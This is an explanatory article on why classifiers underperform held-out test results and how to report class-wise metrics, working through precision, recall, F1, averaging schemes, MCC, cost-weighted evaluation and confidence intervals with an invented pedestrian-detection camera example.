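# Why classifiers do worse in the field than on held-out tests, and how to report class-wise results honestly

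## What does a classification report say, and what does a held-out test promise?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photo by the kind of object it shows. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, which are inputs for which someone has recorded the right answer. Developers keep some of these examples out of training as a held-out test set, then run the finished classifier on them and count its mistakes. They usually summarise the results in a classification report, a table that gives the precision, recall and F1 for each class.

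Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the dominance of held-out testing to a problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded ambitious artificial intelligence projects since the field's early days but had trouble telling whether any of them were making progress. In the late 1980s it switched to concrete prediction problems with public training data, and scored entrants on data they had not seen. Researchers have largely judged progress in machine learning by such scores ever since.

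Someone who plans to use a classifier looks to the same table for its field performance, which is how often it will be right, class by class, on the inputs it receives in actual use. Field performance can be much worse than the table's figures.

### A camera that must notice people

Take an invented camera classifier that must notice people. It looks at one image at a time and gives one of three answers: clear path, vehicle or person. Its developers ran it on 10,000 held-out images, of which 9,000 showed a clear path, 900 a vehicle and 100 a person. A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how many images received each answer:

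| True class | Called clear path | Called vehicle | Called person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Vehicle | 45 | 850 | 5 | 900 |
| Person | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 8,985 | 940 | 75 | 10,000 |

The diagonal cells count the correct answers (8,910, 850 and 60), and each other cell counts one kind of mistake. The most worrying mistakes are the 30 images of a person that the classifier labeled as a clear path.

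In this report, the rows of a confusion matrix are the true classes and the columns are the predictions. *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to evaluation functions in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, uses the same layout, but *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions in the rows. A reader who mistakes one layout for the other will swap precision and recall.

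With more than two classes, the library treats the data as a set of yes-or-no problems, one per class. For the person class, the question is "person or not?", and the 10,000 images divide into 60 true positives (people called people), 40 false negatives (people called something else), 15 false positives (10 clear paths and 5 vehicles called people) and 9,885 true negatives (everything else).

Precision is the share of the cases predicted to be in a class that belong to it. The classifier labeled 75 images "person" and was right about 60 of them, so its precision for people is 60/75 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the cases in a class that the classifier finds, here 60/100 = 0.60. Opitz interprets both as estimates of conditional probabilities. Precision estimates the chance that an image shows a person given that the classifier labeled it "person", and recall estimates the chance that the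 classifier labels an image "person" given that it shows one. Precision matters most to the people who have to respond to the alarm, while recall matters most to the people in front of the camera.

The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that the classifier wrongly puts into it. Here it is 15 of the 9,900 images without a person, or 0.15%. A rate that small can make the classifier look nearly perfect, but the same 15 errors are one in five of its "person" calls, which is the share by which precision falls short of 100%.

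F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 = 0.69

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart. A class with precision 1.00 and recall 0.10 has an ordinary mean of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here that is 120/175. Because the formula simply adds the two kinds of error, F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed person, and few people who run cameras near pedestrians would weigh them equally.

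The same arithmetic gives the other classes:

| Class | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 8,910 | 75 | 90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.075 | 0.99 |
| Vehicle | 850 | 90 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.010 | 0.92 |
| Person | 60 | 15 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0015 | 0.69 |

Support and prevalence describe the test set rather than the classifier. Support is the number of true cases of a class, which is 100 for people. Prevalence is the share of all cases that belong to the class, which is 1% for people in this test set but may differ on the street.

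All these numbers also depend on a threshold. A classifier usually produces a score for each class, and its developers choose how high the "person" score must be before the system treats it as a detection. In a small example from the scikit-learn guide, two positive cases have scores of 0.35 and 0.80, and two negative cases have scores of 0.10 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35 (counting scores equal to the threshold as detections), the classifier flags three cases, two of them correctly, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.00. At 0.40, both fall to 0.50. At 0.80, precision rises to 1.00 and recall stays at 0.50. Raising the threshold can only remove detections, so it never improves recall, but precision can move either way.

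According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the library's June 2026 release added a function that computes a metric at every possible threshold. A classification report covers only one threshold, and it doesn't show which one, because the function that prints the report receives only the predicted labels, not the scores.

### The table as scikit-learn prints it

For the camera, the printed report has this form (the dots stand for the averages, which the next section works out):

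```
              precision    recall  f1-score   support

  clear path       0.99      0.99      0.99      9000
     vehicle       0.90      0.94      0.92       900
      person       0.80      0.60      0.69       100

    accuracy                            ...     10000
   macro avg        ...       ...       ...     10000
weighted avg        ...       ...       ...     10000
```

Each of the first three lines shows the results for one class against the rest. The accuracy line shows the share of all images classified correctly. The last two lines average the class results, first with equal weight for each class and then in proportion to support.

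The summary lines in scikit-learn's *classification_report* depend on the classes requested and the type of data, according to its documentation. If a developer asks for only some of the classes, say vehicle and person without clear path, "micro avg" replaces accuracy. The same happens with multilabel data, where one image can carry several labels, and the report also adds an average over samples. When each image has one label and every class is included, a micro average would only repeat the accuracy, because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, which makes pooled precision and pooled recall equal.

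The function rounds to two decimals by default, so a recall of 0.99 on 9,000 clear images could mean anything from about 45 to about 135 mistakes. That is a range of about 90 images, nearly the size of the whole person class. Zeros can also mislead, because the function issues a warning and prints 0.00 wherever a measure would require dividing by zero. An example in the documentation has two classes with 0.00 in every column and a support of 0. The test contained no examples of those classes, so the zeros don't show that the classifier failed on them.

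The report also doesn't show which classes were mistaken for which. A reader can work out from recall and support that the camera missed 40 people, but only the matrix shows that the classifier called 30 of them a clear path and 10 a vehicle. Other matrices with the same row totals, column totals and diagonal entries produce exactly the same report. The classifier called 25 of the missed people a clear path in one of these matrices and all 40 in another. This difference matters if the machine behind the camera brakes for vehicles as well as people, because it would still brake for a person called a vehicle but not for one called a clear path.

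### Why a test on unseen data means anything

So far, these figures describe only these 10,000 images. Applying the 0.60 to the next person who walks past requires an argument, which starts with how developers divide their data.

Practitioners normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data. They use the validation data to choose which of several models to keep, how long to train and where to put the threshold. They use the test data for one measurement at the very end. Lampert (2018), in the university lecture course *Statistical Machine Learning*, sets out the order. Practitioners first set the test data aside without looking at it, then split the rest into training and validation parts. They train every candidate model on the training part and score it on the validation part. They pick the best candidate, may retrain it on both parts together, and only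 then run it on the test data. One of Lampert's suggested splits is 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test.

The training score itself is poor evidence, because a flexible enough model can memorise its training examples outright and still be reduced to guessing on a new one. The test score is better, and there is a short proof of why. Write f for the classifier, and let the loss ℓ be 1 when f gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right. What everyone wants to know is the expected error, the average loss over everything the source of images could produce:

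R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this, since nobody has access to every image the source could produce. The test set supplies an average over m images instead:

R_test(f) = (1/m) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ)]

Each test image comes from the same distribution as (X, Y) and played no part in choosing f, so each term in the test error has expectation R(f). The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so the test error also has expectation R(f), which makes it an unbiased estimate of the true error.

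The same reasoning covers the class rows. Recall for people is an average over the 100 person images, so it is an unbiased estimate of the chance that this classifier finds the person in a new image from the same source that contains one. Precision works likewise over the 75 images that the classifier called "person". (F1 is not a simple average and carries a small bias, which fades as the counts grow.)

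The argument requires no assumptions about the model. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of passively collected data, presents this as the method's main attraction: if the test set is sampled independently from the true target distribution, observed data alone can validate any hypothesis. A neural network that no one understands gets the same guarantee as a three-line rule. But the guarantee depends entirely on the sampling, and the paper also points out that nothing ensures the sample came from the target distribution.

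"Unbiased" means only that the results from many such test sets would average out to the truth. Any single result can still miss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates that about 10,000 test cases suffice to put the measured error rate within 0.01 of the true one with 95% confidence. The camera's test set has 10,000 images, so its overall error rate is reasonably precise, but its recall for people is less so because it is measured on only 100 of them.

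### The conditions in the promise

Freiesleben and Zezulka reduce the promise to three conditions: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Anybody who wants to use the table for a working camera has to unpack these and add a little:

1. The test images come from the same source as the images the camera will meet, with the same places, weather and equipment, and with the classes in the same proportions.
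2. Each test image is a separate draw. A hundred consecutive frames of one pedestrian are closer to one example than to a hundred.
3. The developers settled the model and the threshold before anyone saw a test result.
4. No information passed from the test data into training, and the images contain no clue to the answer that will be missing in use.
5. The labels are right. Where they are wrong, the score measures agreement with the labellers.
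6. The class in question has enough test cases of its own.

A random split does not guarantee the first condition, although it appears to. Shuffling a collection and cutting it in two makes the test part resemble the training part, but whether either part resembles the images seen in the field depends on how the collection was gathered. If every image comes from one city in summer, the test result applies only to that city in summer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that without assuming a shared distribution, we can conclude nothing about new data unless some further assumption relates the two distributions.

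Violations of the third condition are harder to notice. A developer tests one model, gets an idea from the result, builds a second model, and has only the same test set left to test it on. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that if developers test repeatedly and keep the model with the smallest test error, that error will understate the true one, sometimes substantially. To estimate the effect roughly for the camera, suppose ten candidate models all truly find 60% of people and make unrelated mistakes. On 100 person images, their measured recalls will scatter by about five percentage points around 0.60, and the best of the ten will show about 0.67 on average. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which shrinks the effect. Choosing a threshold by its test score is a smaller version of the same error, which is very common. *Dive into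 Deep Learning* acknowledges that, unless it states otherwise, the accuracies in its own experiments are validation accuracies, with no true test set behind them.

### Better than the other model, or good enough to use?

Developers use this table to see which of two models does better on this data, and operators use it to judge how often the chosen model will fail in use. It is much better suited to the developers' purpose.

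Model rankings may hold up better than scores partly because a test's defects affect every model evaluated on it. If the images are too easy, for example, both models' scores rise, but their order may stay the same, and there is good evidence that it often does. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. *ImageNot* is a dataset of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet's size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on the new data, rank identically on both datasets, with about the same relative improvement from each design to the next. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that the scores themselves, by contrast, do not carry over from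 one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar.

That evidence compares the overall accuracy of whole model designs, retrained for each dataset. It is weaker support for a claim that one particular trained model will keep a narrow lead on one rare class, and *ImageNot* warns against extending its result to scores as measures of what a model can do. Still, if a rival to the camera classifier finds 70 of the same 100 people with no more false alarms, that is a reason to prefer the rival, even if the people on the street are harder to see than those in the test images. But if they are harder to see, neither 0.60 nor 0.70 is a usable forecast of how many of them the camera will miss.

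## Why can the averages look excellent when a rare class fails?

The camera's printed report ended with three summary lines that still lacked their figures. Filled in, they look like this:

```
              precision    recall  f1-score   support

    accuracy                           0.98     10000
   macro avg       0.90      0.84      0.87     10000
weighted avg       0.98      0.98      0.98     10000
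```

Four of these seven averages are 0.98, for a classifier that missed 40 of the 100 people in the test.

The averages differ in how much each class counts. Write K for the number of classes, nₖ for the support of class k and N for the number of images. A macro average is the plain mean over the classes:

macro F1 = (1/K) × ΣF1ₖ = (0.991 + 0.924 + 0.686) / 3 = 0.867

A weighted average multiplies each class's figure by that class's share of the test set:

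weighted F1 = Σ(nₖ/N) × F1ₖ = 0.90 × 0.991 + 0.09 × 0.924 + 0.01 × 0.686 = 0.982

Macro and weighted precision and recall follow the same pattern. Macro recall, for instance, is (0.990 + 0.944 + 0.600) / 3 = 0.845. A micro average skips the class figures and pools the counts of all classes first:

micro precision = ΣTPₖ / (ΣTPₖ + ΣFPₖ)

micro recall = ΣTPₖ / (ΣTPₖ + ΣFNₖ)

People make up 1% of the test images, so their own F1 can contribute at most 0.01 to the weighted F1. Suppose a bad software update makes the classifier call all 100 people a clear path, while it treats every other image as before. The table compares the camera before and after the update, and adds a dummy classifier that answers "clear path" every time without looking:

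| Measure | Camera | Every person called clear | Every image called clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.900 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| Macro F1 | 0.867 | 0.639 | 0.316 |
| Macro recall | 0.845 | 0.645 | 0.333 |
| Recall for people | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The update turned 60 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 0.006. A developer comparing two releases could easily mistake that for noise, but macro F1 and macro recall each fell by at least 0.2, which is hard to overlook.

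But the macro averages make only the change obvious. The original macro F1 of 0.867 doesn't look alarming either, because the two good classes raise it. The weight on people also depends on how many classes the developers made out of everything else. If they split "vehicle" into cars, buses and trucks, there would be five classes, and people would count for a fifth of the macro average instead of a third.

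### One number under several names

When each image has one true label and one predicted label, and every class is included, the micro averages equal the accuracy. ΣTPₖ + ΣFPₖ is the number of predictions and ΣTPₖ + ΣFNₖ is the number of true labels, so both equal N, the number of images. Micro precision and micro recall are therefore both ΣTPₖ/N, and so is their harmonic mean, micro F1. For the camera, all three are 9,820/10,000 = 0.982.

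Weighted recall is also the accuracy, because the weights cancel:

Σ(nₖ/N) × (TPₖ/nₖ) = ΣTPₖ/N

Opitz proves the micro identities in the same way, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluation with clustered data, also notes the micro F1 identity. Accuracy, micro F1 and weighted recall are equal for such a task, so a paper that lists all three is reporting a single result.

The micro identity no longer holds when developers leave a class out of the average. People who build detectors often leave out the "background" class because it isn't what they want to detect. Without clear path, the background class here, the camera has 910 true positives, 105 false positives and 90 false negatives. A clear path called a vehicle now counts only as a false positive, and a person called a clear path counts only as a false negative. Micro precision becomes 0.897, micro recall 0.910 and micro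 F1 0.903. After the bad update, micro F1 is 0.874. Dropping the background makes the failure more visible than it was in accuracy, but vehicles still outnumber people nine to one in the pool.

The identity also fails for multi-label data, because the classifier can give an item more or fewer labels than it has. In *Performance Metrics for Multilabel Emotion Classification*, Hinojosa Lee, Braet and Springael (2024) built lists of emotion words from film subtitles and used them to tag about 38,000 Reddit comments with six emotions. Joy occurred in 21,730 of the comments and fear in 929. At the lowest threshold, the system had a macro F1 of 0.271, a micro F1 of 0.310 and a weighted F1 of 0.504. The choice of average would also have changed which threshold looked best, because weighted F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.3 and micro F1 at 0.5.

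Hinojosa Lee and her co-authors recommend reporting all three averages, which seems sensible. They also recommend optimising the weighted F1 first and then checking the macro F1. That order is harder to defend if performance on the fear class matters, because joy alone has more than half the weight in the weighted F1.

### What each average responds to

Opitz compares the common measures by their properties. One property is that a further mistake should never raise the score. Accuracy and all the macro averages have this property, but weighted F1 does not.

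Weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes another mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 items belong to class A, and the classifier gets all of them right. Another 45 belong to B and 45 to C, and the classifier labels every B as C and every C as B. The weighted F1 is 0.100. If we add one more A item and the classifier labels it B, accuracy falls from 0.100 to 0.099, but weighted F1 rises to 0.104 because the extra item adds weight to the only class with a nonzero F1.

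This flaw can occur only when the weighted F1 is below 0.5 and the test set grows. On a fixed test set, turning a right answer into a wrong one always lowers the weighted F1. The camera's 0.982 is therefore unaffected. The stronger objection to weighted F1 is that it behaves much like accuracy but is harder to interpret, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it.

Macro recall also doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of test images in each class. Suppose the developers had tested the same camera on 10 people instead of 100, with the same pattern of mistakes (6 found, 3 called clear, 1 called a vehicle). Macro recall would still be 0.845, since each class's recall depends only on that class's own images. Accuracy would rise to 0.985, because the test would contain fewer of the images that the camera often gets wrong. Macro F1 would drop to 0.769, because precision for people depends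 on how many other images could be mistaken for people.

Macro recall is the only standard average that doesn't depend on class frequencies. Researchers often choose macro F1 because they want to treat classes equally. For example, *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of language models that classify software requirements, reports only macro F1 in its main text, on the grounds that macro F1 treats all classes equally. It does give each class's score equal weight, but those scores still change with the class frequencies.

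Macro recall estimates the chance that the classifier correctly labels a random image from a randomly chosen class. Any classifier that guesses without looking at the image has an expected macro recall of 1/K, here 0.333, however lopsided the test set is. Opitz also describes a stricter variant, the geometric mean of the recalls. It is 0.825 for the camera and zero after the bad update, because a single recall of zero makes the product zero.

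### Two formulas called macro F1

A reader may still not know which macro F1 a paper used. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in the literature under that name. One averages the class F1 scores, as scikit-learn does. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

The difference is trivial for the camera, 0.867 against 0.871, but Opitz and Burst prove that it can approach 0.5 (or 0.5 − 1/(2K²) when the number of classes, K, is odd, so 0.44 for three classes). They also prove that the harmonic mean of the averages is never the lower of the two. The gap grows when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse.

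Opitz and Burst give an example of a two-class classifier that gets 200 of 10,200 cases right. All 10,000 of its mistakes are cases of one class that it assigned to the other. One class therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and the other has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. Both class F1 scores are 0.02, so averaging them gives a macro F1 of 0.02. The other formula for macro F1 takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Both averages are 0.505, so this formula gives 0.505 for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time. Opitz and Burst also show two classifiers whose ranking depends on the formula. They recommend averaging the class F1 scores, and the alternative seems hard to justify.

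Papers often leave this ambiguity unresolved. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that 10 (23.8%) gave a formula for their metric. About three quarters either gave no argument for choosing their metric or said only that it was standard. Macro F1 was the most common choice. One team reported afterwards that it had developed its system with one macro F1 formula while the organisers scored entries with the other.

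The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 SemEval task on the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. One of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three classes. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy among the top eight, and its recalls were much more even at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, so anyone worried about the weakest class would have picked it instead.

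### Do equal weights reflect harm?

Sometimes a micro average is the right measure. For example, a company might sort scanned forms into folders and have a clerk move each misfiled form by hand, with the same small effort each time. If the test has the same mix of forms as the daily post, accuracy predicts the clerk's workload. A macro average would give a folder that receives ten forms a year as much influence as one that receives ten thousand, which would make no sense here.

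The camera is different because some of its mistakes are much more serious than others. The usual response is to switch to a macro average, which weights classes equally, but equal weights also assume how serious each mistake is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, penalizes each mistake in inverse proportion to the frequency of the true class.

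For the camera, macro recall therefore counts a missed person 90 times as much as a misread clear path. Nobody chose that ratio; the developers happened to have 9,000 clear images and 100 of people. With 900 images of people in the test, it would have been 10. Rarity is also a poor measure of harm. Plastic bags may be rarer on a road than pedestrians, but hitting one matters much less. Macro recall also penalizes calling a person a vehicle as much as calling a person a clear path, although the machine brakes only in the first case.

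### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Many researchers recommend replacing all of these with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. For two classes, it is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1. For "person or not?", the camera's MCC is 0.69, and after the bad update it is about zero.

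Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can both look far too good on imbalanced data. A classifier that always predicts the majority class can have very high accuracy, but its MCC is zero (by convention, since the formula gives 0/0). *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) compares metrics using four basic rates, which are the precision and recall for both the positive and negative classes. A high accuracy or F1 ensures that two of these rates are high, a high balanced accuracy ensures three, and a high MCC ensures all four. A recent guide, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), also describes MCC as particularly informative for imbalanced data.

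The guarantee covers only *high* values of MCC, and low or middling ones are harder to interpret. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier finds 100 of 101 positives and raises 5,000 false alarms on 99,900 negatives. Its MCC is 0.136, which looks close to guessing, although a positive result makes the condition 19 times as likely as before. In another example, classifier A has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset and classifier B has 0.3 on a dataset with 5% positives. Yet B is better on both classes, and it has the higher MCC when both are tested on the same dataset. Chicco and colleagues therefore advise against comparing MCC across datasets, and they recommend it where positives and negatives matter equally. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, similarly traces many misreadings of such metrics to changes in prevalence and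 errors in the reference labels.

Ferrer raises a different objection, that the MCC can favor a system whose mistakes all fall on one class. On a test with 500 cases of each of two classes, a system that makes 250 mistakes has an MCC of 0.50 if it spreads them evenly over the classes and 0.58 if it makes them all on one class. It is hard to see why lopsided mistakes should earn a higher score when the test is balanced.

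Choosing a threshold by MCC can also make a classifier miss most of a rare class. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups and picked the threshold with the highest MCC. The resulting classifier found 77% of the positives when they were 30% of the data, but 31.5% when they were 1%, although the positives looked the same in both cases. Choosing the threshold by F-scores, the family that includes F1, led to the same decline.

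Holzmann and Klar propose modified metrics that limit the decline. At 1% prevalence, the threshold chosen using one of their modified versions of MCC finds 70% of the positives. But the share of negatives classified correctly drops from 99.4% to 92.9%, which means about 17 extra false alarms for each extra positive found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which can't be determined from counts alone.

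With more than two classes, MCC has a further weakness. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of how to decide when to stop training, gives the multiclass formula:

MCC = (cs − Σpₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σpₖ²)(s² − Σtₖ²)]

Here c is the number of correct answers, s the number of cases, pₖ the number of times the classifier answered k, and tₖ the number of true cases of k. The camera's multiclass MCC is 0.902, and it falls only to 0.865 after the update that leaves the camera unable to recognize people. The paper describes MCC as taking all entries of the confusion matrix into account, but they affect it only through the number of correct answers and the row and column totals. So with three or more classes, a classifier that mislabels people as vehicles gets the same MCC as one that mislabels them as clear paths, if those totals are the same.

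### Putting a price on each mistake

The alternative that Ferrer defends is expected cost. Someone writes down a cost cᵢⱼ for giving answer j when the truth is i, and the measure is the average cost per case:

expected cost = (1/N) × Σ cᵢⱼ × Nᵢⱼ

where Nᵢⱼ is the count in that cell of the confusion matrix. Accuracy is the special case in which every mistake costs 1 (expected cost is then one minus the accuracy). Ferrer notes that textbooks routinely explain expected cost while machine learning papers rarely use it. Speech researchers are an exception: it is their standard measure for speaker verification, including in the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute.

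Here is an invented set of costs for the camera, in units of one needless stop:

| True class | Called clear path | Called vehicle | Called person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Person | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its count gives a total of 4,015 over the 10,000 images, or 0.40 per image. The 30 people misclassified as a clear path account for 3,000 of that. After the bad update, the cost per image is 1.10, nearly three times as high, while accuracy changed by 0.006.

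Expected cost also differs between the confusion matrices that produce identical printed reports. It is 0.36 per image in the matrix where the camera classified 25 of the 40 missed people as a clear path, and 0.48 in the one where it classified all 40 that way, although even MCC is the same for both.

To judge whether a cost is good or bad, Ferrer divides it by the cost of the best fixed answer, the one a system would give if it never looked at its input. For the camera, that answer is "vehicle". It keeps the machine braking all the time, at a cost of 0.92 per image. The normalised cost is 0.40/0.92 = 0.44 for the original camera and 1.20 after the update. Above 1, the operators would do better to unplug the classifier and leave the brakes on. (A better threshold might rescue it. Ferrer treats a value above 1 as a sign that something is wrong with how the system turns scores into decisions.)

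The penalties used to score a classifier's mistakes can also be used to choose its answers. By default, a classifier gives the most probable answer, which is the best rule only if all mistakes carry the same penalty. Suppose the camera must choose between "clear path" and "person", with a penalty of 100 for missing a person and 1 for a false alarm. If the probability of a person is p, the expected penalty is 100p for answering "clear path" and 1 − p for answering "person". "Person" therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, whereas the default rule would choose it only when p exceeds 50%.

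### Who sets the costs?

All this depends on someone assigning a penalty to each kind of error. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) calls this difficult and subjective, and points out that a clinician and a patient might weigh the errors of a diagnostic test differently. Ferrer recommends consulting experts in the task.

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) instead showed street scenes to 520 members of the public and collected 5,045 ratings of how bad particular confusions would be, on a scale from 1 (as bad as mistaking a car for a bus) to a million. Participants told to imagine themselves as passengers in the self-driving car gave mistaking a human for drivable road an average rating of about 55,000, while those told to imagine themselves outside the car gave it about 320,000. Women's average was about 11 times men's.

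Chan and colleagues then used these costs in the decision rule of a neural network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Compared with the default rule, the combined costs from all participants raised recall for human pixels from 91.8% to 94.3% and lowered precision from 88.2% to 85.5%. Overall quality across classes, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 90.0% to 81.6%.

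The "passengers" assigned a lower cost to overlooking a human than the people outside the car did, yet their costs produced slightly higher recall for humans (94.6% against 93.7%). Only the *relative* costs affect the decisions, and the people outside had also assigned higher costs to mistaking other things for humans. So people can state their priorities sincerely and still get a classifier that doesn't reflect them. Chan and colleagues take no position on whether a real car should use the surveyed costs.

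I don't think these difficulties count in favour of the usual averages, since those also contain costs, only unstated ones.

*Never mind the metrics* suggests that evaluators who use such a metric should at least say that they treat false alarms and misses as equally serious. *SoftMCC* (2026), which proposes a variant of MCC for choosing between models, points to cost curves and related methods that make the assumed range of misclassification costs explicit.

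It is often enough to know a range for how much worse one error is than another. At the camera's current threshold, and with the weights of the other errors fixed, the classifier is better than permanent braking as long as mistaking a person for a clear path is less than about 273 times as bad as a needless stop. People who could never agree on an exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 273.

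## How much can a few dozen examples of a class prove?

Every figure so far for how well the camera finds people, including the break-even ratio of 273, comes from 100 images. In another 100 images from the same source, the camera might have found 55 people, or 66. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance alone. If the test were repeated many times, a method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The percentage that actually do is called the method's coverage, and for some popular methods it is far below 95%.

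Most studies that report F1 give no confidence interval for it, according to *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023). In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) searched informally for psychology articles that evaluated language models with metrics such as F1 and found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty.

### Intervals for recall and precision

Each image of a person is a trial with two outcomes, found or missed. If the true recall is p, the recall p̂ measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps every p that is close enough to the measured value:

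|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.60 and n = 100, this gives 0.50 to 0.69. So the test can't distinguish a camera that finds half of all people from one that finds more than two thirds. For precision, n is 75, the number of images the camera labeled "person".

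| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, clear path | 8,910 of 9,000 | 0.990 | 0.988 to 0.992 |
| Recall, vehicle | 850 of 900 | 0.944 | 0.928 to 0.958 |
| Recall, person | 60 of 100 | 0.600 | 0.502 to 0.691 |
| Precision, person | 60 of 75 | 0.800 | 0.696 to 0.875 |

Anything computed from these counts is also uncertain. The camera classified 30 of the 100 people as a clear path, and the interval for that share is 0.22 to 0.40. If the other counts stay fixed, the break-even ratio could range from about 207 to 374.

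The textbook alternative is the Wald interval, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which uses the measured recall instead of the true recall in the standard error. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation. Its lower end is the recall at which finding 60 or more people out of 100 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the recall at which finding 60 or fewer would have that probability.

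| People found | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.504 to 0.696 | 0.502 to 0.691 | 0.497 to 0.697 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.296 to 0.904 | 0.313 to 0.832 | 0.262 to 0.878 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.722 to 1.000 | 0.692 to 1.000 |

The choice of interval hardly matters for 60 of 100, but the Wald interval fails badly in the last row. A classifier with a true recall of 0.95 finds all ten people about 60% of the time, and the Wald interval then shrinks to a single point that excludes the true recall. In Anglin's simulation of this case, the Wald interval contained the true recall only 40% of the time.

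More cases do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that for a true proportion of 0.005, coverage is 94.5% at 591 cases but 79.2% at 592. For 40 cases or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

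Intervals can also mislead when developers compare two models on the same images. The rival classifier found 70 of the same 100 people, and its interval of 0.60 to 0.78 overlaps the camera's. That overlap doesn't show whether the rival is better, because the answer depends on the images where the two disagree, and those can differ even when the recalls are fixed at 0.60 and 0.70. If the rival found the camera's 60 people and 10 more, all 10 disagreements would go the same way, which would happen about once in 500 tests if neither were better. If it found 25 people that the camera missed and missed 15 that the camera found, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

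### F1 and the averages

These formulas are for the share of successes in a fixed number of trials, so none of them applies directly to F1. F1 counts each true positive twice, and its denominator depends on the classifier's mistakes. A macro average also combines classes with very different amounts of data.

One solution is the bootstrap. A computer draws 10,000 images at random from the test set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the measure on them, repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works for nearly any measure, but it can only reuse mistakes already in the test set. If the camera had found all 100 people, every resample would have a recall of 1.00. When Anglin simulated test sets of 30 to 100 cases with 10% positives, the bootstrap interval for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding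 one invented case to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before resampling raised coverage to about 95%.

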